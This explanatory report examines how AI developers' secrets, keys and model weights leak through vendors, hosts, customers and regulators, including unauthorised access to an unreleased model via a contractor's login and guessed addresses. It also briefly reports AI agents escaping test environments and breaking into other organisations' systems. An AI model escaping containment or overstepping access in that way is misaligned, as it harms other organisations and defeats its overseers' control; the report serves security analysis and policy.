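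Departing staff can also take a vendor's documents with them. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor, accusing an executive who had moved from Scale to Mercor of downloading over 100 confidential files, including plans for one big client, and passing them to his new employer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Scale also said that Mercor's lawyer had conceded that the files were still on the executive's personal Google Drive. These are one side's allegations, and they concern Scale's own business plans. But a plan for winning more work from a developer could show what that developer wants to buy, which gives the developer an interest in the dispute even though it isn't a party.

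### How stolen access differs

A thief who steals a credential gains nothing until they use it to send a query, and the owner can stop further harm by cancelling it, but only after noticing the theft. A stolen file is out of the owner's control as soon as it is copied.

Attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets a program send queries to a model, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A developer had given METR the credits for free. The key was on a rented cloud computer where a METR researcher was running AI agents in March 2026. The researcher had put the computer behind a Google sign-in page, but a flaw in the app turned the sign-in check off without any warning (METR, 2026). ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping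 API keys* reports that nobody noticed for weeks.

The key gave access only to publicly available models, so the attackers gained free computing but no secrets. METR also handles more sensitive material, but the researcher had no access to it. METR believes that the attackers in this incident and another one did not reach any sensitive material, though it acknowledges that some sensitive model output was accessible in principle. If the researcher had kept a key to an unreleased model on the same computer, the same mistake would have let strangers use that model for weeks.

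A developer can in principle spot stolen access in its own records, because every query must reach a machine that runs the model. Heavy use is the most obvious clue, but $600,000 worth still went unnoticed. A group that sent a few dozen harmless queries a day would be much harder to find.

### The group that reached Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it was also good at exploiting such flaws.

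A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing an unnamed person and documents that its reporters had seen. The group belonged to a channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members look for unreleased AI models. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how the group got in. For that, the public has mainly the group's own account.

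In that story, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some permission to use Anthropic's systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, says the group guessed the new model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* says more specifically that the group knew how Anthropic formatted its web addresses. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* puts more emphasis on the contractor's employee, who allegedly used the job's access and common online research tools, then let the others in.

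These accounts largely agree, but they draw on the same Bloomberg reporting, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The group seems to have done little with the model. Tom's Hardware reports that it used Mythos for simple tasks, such as creating websites, and avoided anything related to cybersecurity. That account also comes from the group, which has an interest in appearing harmless. SC Media adds that the group found and tested other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, the weakness was not limited to the hurried launch of Mythos, and people with worse intentions might have exploited it too.

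Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. The phrase "a report" suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the access from Bloomberg, two weeks after it began. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic has not publicly named the vendor, and no outcome of its investigation is public.

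David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the companies in Project Glasswing. More users do mean more people who might share a login. But the group reportedly got in through a contractor that worked for Anthropic, not through one of the companies invited to test the model, so a shorter list of invited companies might have made no difference.

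Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China must have done so already. That goes well beyond the evidence. The group had help from somebody with legitimate access, and a foreign intelligence service would need similar help or another way in. Intelligence services are good at recruiting such people, so the possibility deserves investigation.

### How a leak at one vendor can help an intruder at another

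If the reports are right, a chain of events ran from a tampered security scanner to an unreleased AI model in 19 days. The evidence for each step is different:

- LiteLLM believes that the attackers reached it through Trivy, and called in Mandiant to examine the evidence.
- Mercor has confirmed that the attack on LiteLLM affected it.
- The claim that information from Mercor helped the group find Mythos rests on Bloomberg's reporting. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Mercor's mentions it.

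The last step is the least certain and the most important, because it involves a kind of information that nobody was worried about. When Mercor's customers investigated the breach, they had good reason to look first for grading rules and training data. But a week later, the pattern of Anthropic's web addresses was reportedly what mattered. That pattern has no value to a rival that wants to build a model, but it might be all that someone with a contractor's login still needs to gain access.

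Mercor's part may have been small. A person who worked with Anthropic's systems every day might have known the pattern already, or guessed it after a few attempts. In that case, the contractor's login mattered more than the leaked information, which only saved the group some time. The reports don't make clear whether the group would have failed without the leaked information, or how the group obtained it from the material Lapsus$ had been trying to sell.

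Either way, after a breach at a vendor, a developer should ask what someone with a little access of their own could learn from the stolen files, as well as what a competitor could do with them. Account names, addresses and login instructions could all be useful to someone with that access.

A better defence is for the server that runs an unreleased model to check whether each account has permission to use that model, and refuse the query if it doesn't. An intruder who guesses the address then still can't use the model. The Scale documents had a simpler form of the same weakness, because anyone with the link could read them. In both cases, security depended at least partly on outsiders not knowing where to look. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly criticises Anthropic for restricting the model through vendors' environments instead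 of technical controls.

### Whose breach was it?

The table applies the four questions about control to the main cases. It counts the METR theft separately because the stolen key did not give access to any secrets.

| Case | Who controlled the machines | Whose credentials | Through the developer's systems? | Who had the duty | Type of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor files | Mercor | Reportedly Mercor's | No | Mercor | Third-party |
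| Scale AI documents | Scale AI | None | No | Scale AI | Third-party |
| METR's key | METR's researcher | METR's | Yes, as a normal user | METR | No secrets lost |
| Mythos access | Unclear | Reportedly a contractor's | Probably | Both | Unsettled |

Scale stored its documents on machines owned by Google, which was also one of the developers whose manuals were exposed. Scale still controlled the documents because it chose who could open each file.

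The Mythos case is harder to classify because Anthropic's phrase "third-party vendor environments" could mean either a system that the vendor runs, from which its staff work on Anthropic's models, or one that Anthropic runs and sets aside for its vendors. As with any contractor's account, the company that ran the system is the one that was breached.

Anthropic's statement that it had found no compromise of its own systems is consistent with either possibility. People who log in with a valid account may run their questions on the developer's machines without breaking into anything.

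The reported method gives some reason to think that Anthropic was at least partly responsible. Knowing an address should not be enough to use a restricted model. If a contractor's ordinary account worked for Mythos and other unreleased models, then either the account had been given too much permission or nothing was checking its permission. The developer normally sets and checks these permissions. But Anthropic may have given the vendor permission to test all these models and let it decide which of its staff could use each one. In that case, the vendor would be responsible for failing to keep its employee away from Mythos.

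So we still need to know who decided what that account could reach. If the vendor did, Anthropic could reduce the risk by choosing vendors more carefully or giving them less. But if Anthropic did, changing vendors would not fix the weakness.

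## Customers, researchers and hosts that hold model weights

The group that gained access to Mythos could send it questions but never held a copy of it. Nearly all of a developer's customers are in the same position. They send text over the internet to a model running on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and receive only its answers. A thief who breaks into such a customer's systems can read its questions and answers or steal its access key, but can't take the weights, because the customer doesn't have them.

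A few outsiders hold developers' model weights. Some developers give a copy to an early customer or to researchers. Cloud companies run models on their machines, and some other companies and governments install models on their own computers.

### Why control of the machine matters

Encrypting model weights on disk prevents a thief who steals the disk from reading them. But the computer has to decrypt the weights and load them into its processors' memory to run the model. Anyone with full control of the machine can then usually copy them or find the decryption key. The main exception is a secure enclave, hardware that prevents even the machine's owner from reading the data inside it. A contract can forbid a customer to copy the weights, but without an enclave the customer's administrators can generally still copy them.

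The table applies this reasoning to each arrangement, assuming that nobody uses a secure enclave. Details differ between developers.

| Arrangement | Who controls the hardware | Who can read the weights | What a thief would have to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer that only queries the model | Developer or cloud company | Nobody at the customer | The customer's defences, but they lead only to answers |
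| Early-access customer with a copy | Customer | Its administrators and any staff who have the file | The customer's ordinary security, or nothing if the thief is one of those staff |
| Approved researcher | Researcher or university | The researcher, close colleagues and administrators | The security of whichever recipient is most careless |
| Cloud platform | Cloud company | Some of the cloud company's engineers, and the developer's staff if they run the service | The barriers between cloud customers and the limits on outgoing data, or a developer's login |
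| Customer's own data centre | Customer | The customer's administrators | The customer's network defences |
| Government's classified machine | Government | Administrators with security clearance | Isolation from the internet, guards and the vetting of staff |

### Two leaks of copies that developers had handed out

In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model with researchers it had approved, and somebody then posted the weights publicly. Meta could choose who got a copy, but it had little control over what each researcher did with the file or how well they protected the computer it was on.

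A developer could be right to trust every researcher it approved and still lose the file, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the file in a given year, the probability of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the risk is about 1 per cent with ten recipients and about 63 per cent with a thousand.

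A leak is also harder to trace when many recipients hold the weights. If they all get identical files, a leaked copy doesn't show whose it was, and the developer needs other evidence, such as the leaker's messages. To make copies traceable, a developer can give each recipient's copy a slightly different watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model.

The French developer Mistral had watermarked the model that leaked in January 2024. The file, called Miqu 70b, spread from the anonymous message board 4chan and attracted attention for its performance. According to The Decoder, it equalled or beat Mixtral, then the strongest model whose weights Mistral gave away, in most early tests by users, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Users guessed that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat reports that some suspected the company of leaking it deliberately, while others suspected an employee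 or a customer.

On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces. He said the file was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. He mentioned the watermark but didn't name the customer or say whether the watermark had led Mistral to it, so the only public evidence of who leaked the file is Mistral's own account.

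If Mensch was right, this third-party breach involved no break-in, because the customer had received the model lawfully and its employee already had access. Mistral shares some of the responsibility, since Mensch also said that the company had distributed the model "quite openly".

He publicly confirmed the leak and played it down, which he had an obvious interest in doing. His description of the model as old was true but a little misleading. In some tests Miqu beat Mistral Medium, a better, closed model that the company was selling, so the leak gave people a free substitute for it.

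Miqu was also a quantised copy, meaning that someone had stored the model's weights as shorter numbers, which makes the file smaller but the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at four bits, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A thief could send the smaller file over a connection of 100 megabits per second in about 47 minutes. A leading model of three terabytes would take nearly three days at the same speed, giving the victim much more time to notice. But a thief with enough control of the machine could quantise that model too before sending it.

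Neither Meta nor Mistral could recall its model. The owner of a stolen key can cancel it, but a developer can't disable stolen weights remotely, because they run on any suitable computer, even one without an internet connection. The developer can ask a website to take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it and post it elsewhere. A watermark may prove where a copy came from, but it doesn't stop the copy from working.

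### Weights on cloud platforms

A developer can run its model on rented cloud machines or let the cloud company run the service, as Anthropic sometimes does. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a monitoring system that looks for misuse by business customers or their AI agents. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud company operates this system and all the data stays in its own environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The weights are presumably there too, since the model can't run without them.

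According to the announcement, customers store their conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review them. These measures don't protect the model weights. The keys encrypt only the customers' data, and engineers who maintain the cloud service could still copy the model even if nobody at the cloud company could read conversations. To prevent this, a developer has to negotiate separate controls, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights and an alarm for unusually large transfers.

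An outsider would find it much harder to steal model weights from a large cloud company than from a university department, because the company has more money and specialists to devote to security. But a successful thief could also gain more, since one cloud company may hold several developers' weights.

It would often be easier for a thief to find a developer's login than to break into the host. Wiz, which investigated TeamPCP, examined 50 leading AI companies and found that 65 per cent had exposed working credentials on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. Many were in places a company might forget to check, such as deleted copies of projects. One company had exposed tokens for Hugging Face, a site that stores AI models. The tokens gave direct access to the weights of about a thousand private models.

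Wiz found an exposure there but did not report a theft. If a thief had used the tokens, the breach would have been on the developer's side, because the developer controlled the account. Half of Wiz's attempts to warn the affected companies got no reply or failed to reach anyone. A developer that can't receive a warning may leave its models exposed long after an outsider has discovered the problem.

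### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, has OpenAI models on one of its own supercomputers. In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a machine built with Nvidia processors, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI said that researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

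Venado then moved to a classified network. Mark Chadwick, a senior official at Los Alamos, said that this had always been the plan (*Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science*, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by 28 August the machine was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The NNSA (2025) published its own version of the announcement the same day but mentioned only "o-series" models.

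A classified network is separate from the public internet and admits only people with security clearance. The strangers who used METR's stolen key could do so from anywhere, but a thief who wanted the weights on Venado would need an insider, or a way to get malware in and a large file out. Few of OpenAI's ordinary customers could protect the weights as well. But the weights are held at a nuclear weapons laboratory, which foreign intelligence services already have strong reasons to target.

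The announcements name the machine, the type of network and the laboratories that share it, but not who can read the weights. The laboratory's administrators probably can, unless OpenAI insisted on hardware that prevents it. Outsiders also can't tell what happened to any copies that OpenAI or Microsoft made while moving the model to the laboratory. Such copies could be easier to steal than the one on Venado.

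The isolation that protects the model from thieves probably also prevents OpenAI from monitoring it. OpenAI would have to rely on the government to notice and report a theft, and the government might hesitate to report one if the details were classified.

The o3 model on Venado has lost much of its value to a thief since August 2025. If the cost of matching a given model falls fourfold a year, matching o3 would cost about a sixth as much by the end of 2026. The same protection would matter much more for a model that OpenAI had not yet released, or for one whose cyberattack abilities it had decided to restrict.

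### A test of hosting companies

Los Alamos is unusually well defended. A test by the security company Dragos between July and November 2026 gives some idea of how easily thieves can get into commercial hosts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos planted traceable secrets in two million prompts (the requests that customers send to a model) and found breaches at three hosts. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, led the work.

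The secrets included web addresses and genuine keys to Amazon Web Services cloud accounts. The accounts were empty and recorded all activity. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, and no legitimate system had a reason to use it. If someone tried a key, Dragos therefore knew that someone had read that prompt, and could look up which model and host it had gone to.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* gives the fullest account of the results. The first theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one host during a few short periods in late October. They got every request from those periods, including some that the host had rejected before any model ran. From this pattern, Dragos inferred that the thieves were copying requests as they arrived at the host, before they reached the model. The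 inference is a good one, since a thief deeper in the system should not have seen the rejected requests.

The thieves tried some keys within hours and made tens of thousands of requests to AWS with them. One attacker seems to have had access to two hosts at once, because keys from both were found on the same rented server. None of the three hosts knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

Sellers on a marketplace for AI computing also read the planted secrets, without breaking in. They offered models at the lowest price, switched on logging and collected the prompts that customers sent. Dragos also traced about two thousand routes that its requests took between companies, and several hundred passed through a system that it couldn't identify. A customer may therefore not know how many companies can read a prompt.

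Some of the stolen prompts were sent with a setting called zero data retention, under which a host promises not to store a request after processing it. The setting can't stop an intruder from copying a request on arrival, even if the host deletes its own copy a moment later. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* treats the theft of these prompts as a failure of the setting, which is fair only where a company kept prompts it had promised to delete.

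OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, responded by removing three hosts. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the connections through which hosts offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says some of the 125 were only a precaution. The company notified customers who might be affected and said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. As with Mixpanel and OpenAI, this may be true, but it doesn't help the customers whose prompts were stolen.

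ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the removed hosts as Together AI, Phala and Novita. But OpenRouter had not named them as of 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Whether or not OpenRouter removed them, ENTER.CO relays an explanation from each company:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
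- Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- Novita said that a configuration error had sent some requests to the model's developer, MiniMax, between May and November.

Novita describes a mistake rather than a theft, so these may not be the three hosts where Dragos found attackers. Dragos hasn't named those hosts.

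### What the test can show about weights

The experiment measured leaks of customers' prompts. A planted key can reveal that someone has read a request, but the experiment had no way to detect whether someone had copied a model. Like the Mixpanel theft, the thefts it found don't count as third-party breaches of a developer's secrets, unless the developer's own staff had put such secrets in their prompts.

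Stealing weights from the same hosts could be harder than stealing prompts. Weights take up far more data than a prompt, and a thief who copies requests as they arrive may never reach the machine that holds the model. The attack Phala describes is more worrying, because the attacker got into a server that handled requests for the model and took credentials from it. An intruder with that access might also be able to reach the weights. But DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so the machine may have held no secret weights.

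The test results are hard to apply to closed models. Anyone with suitable machines, including a small company with poor security, can host a model whose weights are public, while a developer that keeps its weights secret can choose a few large hosts and demand better security from them. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the test doesn't show that all hosts leak. Nor can results from three unnamed hosts establish how secure Amazon or Google is.

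The figure of three is probably too low, even for prompts, because Dragos could detect only thieves who used what they had stolen. The experiment would have missed anyone who copied the prompts but never tried a key or opened a link.

A stolen prompt could still lead to stolen weights. Suppose a bank keeps its licensed copy of a model in an AWS account, and one of its programmers pastes the account's key into a prompt while asking another model for help. A thief who reads the prompt can try the key within hours, as these thieves did, and may find the weights. Nobody has reported such a case, but it requires only an ordinary mistake and a type of theft that Dragos observed repeatedly.

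### Whether thieves have taken a leading model's weights this way

No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights from a host or customer is documented up to late 2026. The Mistral leak comes closest, because it involved a customer and a copy not meant for the public. But by Mistral's account, the model was an old one it had handed out freely, and the leaker was the customer's employee, who already had access.

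The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. The three hosts in the Dragos test didn't notice thieves who were stealing requests and trying out the keys, and a careful thief would be harder to spot. A host that did notice might tell only the developer. The public learned about LLaMA and Miqu because somebody posted the files publicly, which a spy or a competitor would have good reason to avoid.

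## What regulators and auditors can obtain, and how they must protect it

A developer can choose its customers and hosts but not its regulators, and some regulators can legally demand access. The European Union has gone furthest in creating this power. Its 2024 AI Act covers every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American ones. The European Commission's AI Office supervises all these developers.

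### The documents developers send

The AI Office probably gets most of its information from routine paperwork rather than inspections. Developers had to follow the rules from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that during that year the AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions with them. Most developers of the most advanced models have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

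artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists what signatories give the AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models must send an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks, within five business days of confirming it. Before releasing a model, they also submit a report on the risks they found, their safeguards and the results of outside tests. A separate form covers the model's architecture and size, the training method and the reasons for it, and the sources of the training data. Developers keep this form for at least ten years and send the latest version when the AI Office asks.

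All of this involves copies leaving the developer. The documents don't contain model weights, so a thief couldn't use them to run a model. But a completed form would include the kind of detail that OpenAI left out of its public report on GPT-4, and an account of the training method would be useful to a competitor.

Developers that haven't signed the Code also have to produce documents. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation the Act requires them to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. It has to state its purpose and specify what it wants. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

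### Inspecting code and weights

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself when documents aren't enough to tell whether a developer is complying, or when the Office is investigating a risk of large-scale harm. The Office can use an API, the interface through which programs send queries to a model, or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

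The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out how such tests work. Article 2(2) extends access beyond source code to model weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

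Commission staff could examine the weights in the developer's offices or through a remote connection to its machines, without a copy leaving the developer. But "access to model weights" could also mean a file sent to the Commission's own computers, and Article 2 does not rule that out. The Commission has to specify the technical means of access in each decision, so they may differ between models.

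A developer could reasonably argue that the Commission doesn't need a copy of its weights if a test works just as well on the developer's own machines. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the test, and Article 78 of the AI Act limits the Commission to data that is strictly necessary. The Commission could reply that a developer that controls the machine can watch the test or interfere with it, and that Article 2(2) forbids constraints that would materially impede an evaluation. Nobody has publicly tested either argument.

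The Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. An environment that runs the models would need copies of their weights, which would make it a target for anyone who wanted to steal several developers' weights from one place. If it only sent queries to the developers, the weights would stay where they are.

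### Switching off the logs

Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to keep the test sound and confidential. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions in the logs and train its model on them.

But developers also use logs to detect stolen logins. If a thief stole a Commission evaluator's login while logging was off, the developer might have no record of the theft. The Commission could keep its own log, and its general duty to protect the information probably requires something like this, but Article 2 doesn't mention a log.

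A narrow order would avoid most of this problem. The developer could stop recording questions and answers but continue to monitor how much data leaves its systems. That would keep the Commission's questions secret without hiding a transfer of several terabytes. The words "to the extent necessary" favour a narrow order.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run a test on its behalf. It may choose them through an open call or directly from the Act's Scientific Panel, which has 60 members according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

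Under Article 3 of the implementing regulation, the Commission must assess an expert's security before the appointment, and the expert must commit to maintaining it throughout. The Commission may end the appointment if the expert fails to keep adequate protections. Experts have the same duties under Article 78 as the Commission. Developers can object to an expert who lacks the independence or knowledge the Act requires.

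These rules don't require experts to receive a copy, and an expert could do all the work through a login. But Article 3 requires experts to keep sensitive information available to the Commission, which suggests the drafters expected some experts to hold files.

The article names no technical standard, so protection depends largely on how closely the Commission checks. An expert needs only security protocols or "access to" them, and a university researcher could meet that requirement with the university's ordinary IT rules. A check before the appointment might not catch a fault like the one that exposed METR's key, and dismissing an expert after a breach doesn't recover what was taken.

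### Who can read the Commission's file

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer preliminary findings, a written account of what it believes the developer did wrong. Under Article 8, the developer then receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer hires and names in advance, can normally see the entire file without redactions.

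The company under investigation already knows its own secrets, so the risk is to others whose documents are in the file. If the Commission investigates one developer and asks a second how it tests for the same danger, an expert working for the first could read the second's answer in full. The expert may use the answer only for the case and may not pass it on, even to the client. An expert who goes to work for the client or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

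That works reasonably well for files, but less well for a short training method, which the expert can remember after returning the document. In such cases the Commission can withhold all or part of a document, but only in exceptional circumstances.

Under Article 8, the Commission can choose to send the documents to the experts electronically or have the experts read them on its premises. Only reading them on the premises avoids creating another copy.

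A developer's source code can also end up in the file when the developer answers preliminary findings. The developer chooses what evidence to submit, which may include code, but Article 14 requires it to send everything digitally, so a copy certainly leaves the developer. Each document needs an electronic signature, which shows who signed it and whether anyone has altered it but doesn't keep its contents secret. The Commission can issue technical specifications for sending documents, but Article 14 doesn't itself require encryption. It allows delivery by hand only when digital transmission and registered mail are both impossible or exceedingly difficult, so a developer that merely thinks a courier is safer probably can't use one.

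If a company doesn't identify its secrets when the Commission asks, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, the company has a week to object. A company that volunteers a document in these proceedings automatically agrees that other parties may see it under Article 8.

### What Article 78 requires

The main duty to protect all this information is in Article 78 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 78 Confidentiality*. It covers the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, and it mentions trade secrets and source code specifically. Those who receive the information have to respect its confidentiality, and authorities have three more duties:

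- They may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers.
- They must have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" to protect what they obtain.
- They must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

Article 78 began to apply on 2 August 2025, although websites about the Act give different dates. The confusion comes from Article 113, which sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but lists Article 78 as an exception. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* has the original wording and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* has the text as amended in 2026, and both give the same date for Article 78. The earlier date makes sense because developers were already sending information to the AI Office during the year before enforcement began.

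The cybersecurity duty is general and doesn't specify encryption, isolated networks or background checks for staff. It can therefore cover new kinds of attack, but a developer can't easily tell whether the Commission is meeting it. That matters more because the TeamPCP attackers reached one of the Commission's cloud accounts in the spring of 2026.

The duty to delete may do little to protect secrets that lose their value quickly. The Commission normally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Under Article 10 of the implementing regulation, each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission could reasonably claim to need its evidence for that long. A secret training method may be worthless after two years, which could be long before the Commission deletes it. Deletion helps more with secrets that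 last, such as the layout of a data centre.

Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Sharing a file this way increases the number of places it could be stolen from.

### What the Commission has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by the 26th.

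In that report Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity and the physical protection of their models. She wanted to know how they would prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access developers gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored their models after release. It sent separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies.

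One of the first things the Commission did with its new powers was to ask developers how they guard against theft, since it can hardly judge their security without asking. But a complete answer would be one of the most useful documents in the AI Office for someone planning to steal a model. Villasenor had a similar concern about the American reporting rule of 2023. A developer can reduce the risk by describing its precautions in general terms and showing the details in person, if the Commission accepts that.

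The Commission later sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying in early November that the Commission had sent these questions the previous Friday. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which were in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the request to October, so there may have been two rounds.

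Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, though possibly not until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". No public report describes a request for source code or weights. If proceedings begin, the rules on access to the file could matter for the first time.

The companies might also dispute how far the Commission's powers reach. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some specialists think this exemption covers the escapes, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, developers would have stronger grounds to refuse questions about their unreleased models, which a thief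 would most like to reach.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Maria Federica Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026). This would give the Commission deeper access but could leave fewer copies of developers' secrets in Brussels. Martino Lena argues that access alone isn't enough, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She wants them to disclose those decisions. A record of when a developer stopped testing would be much less useful to a thief than the model's architecture.

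### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 92. The best-known state law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a report on each new model and a safety framework that includes how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

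They also file some material privately with the state's Office of Emergency Services, mainly reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of how they assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally.

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The AI Office, by contrast, receives the full version of a signatory's framework. A thief who broke into the Californian office would find summaries, but no code or weights unless a developer had sent them unnecessarily. The Californian office must still protect the reports on internal use from intruders and limit access to staff who need them.

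Illinois will also require developers to undergo audits from 2028. Auditors have to examine the evidence behind a developer's claims, so audits could show outsiders much more than California's summaries do. Whether audits also create more copies of that evidence will depend largely on where the auditors work and what they are allowed to take with them.

At the federal level, developers cooperate voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let CAISI's predecessor test their major new models before and after release. These tests mostly require access to the model, not a copy of it. A developer can stop cooperating if it loses confidence in CAISI's security, so CAISI has a stronger incentive to protect that access than a regulator with the power to compel it would have.

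### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also relies on developers' agreement, as no law obliges them to give it anything. Developers have still given it a lot. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had let the institute and CAISI test versions of its systems ranging from fully protected to unprotected, and had shown them documentation of its safeguards and their known weaknesses.

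That information could help a criminal more than most of what California collects by law. Developers can therefore expose more dangerous secrets when they grant access voluntarily than when they file what the law requires.

### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

Private auditors get what their contracts with developers allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers share secrets, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time and rarely publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell how well an auditor has to protect those secrets.

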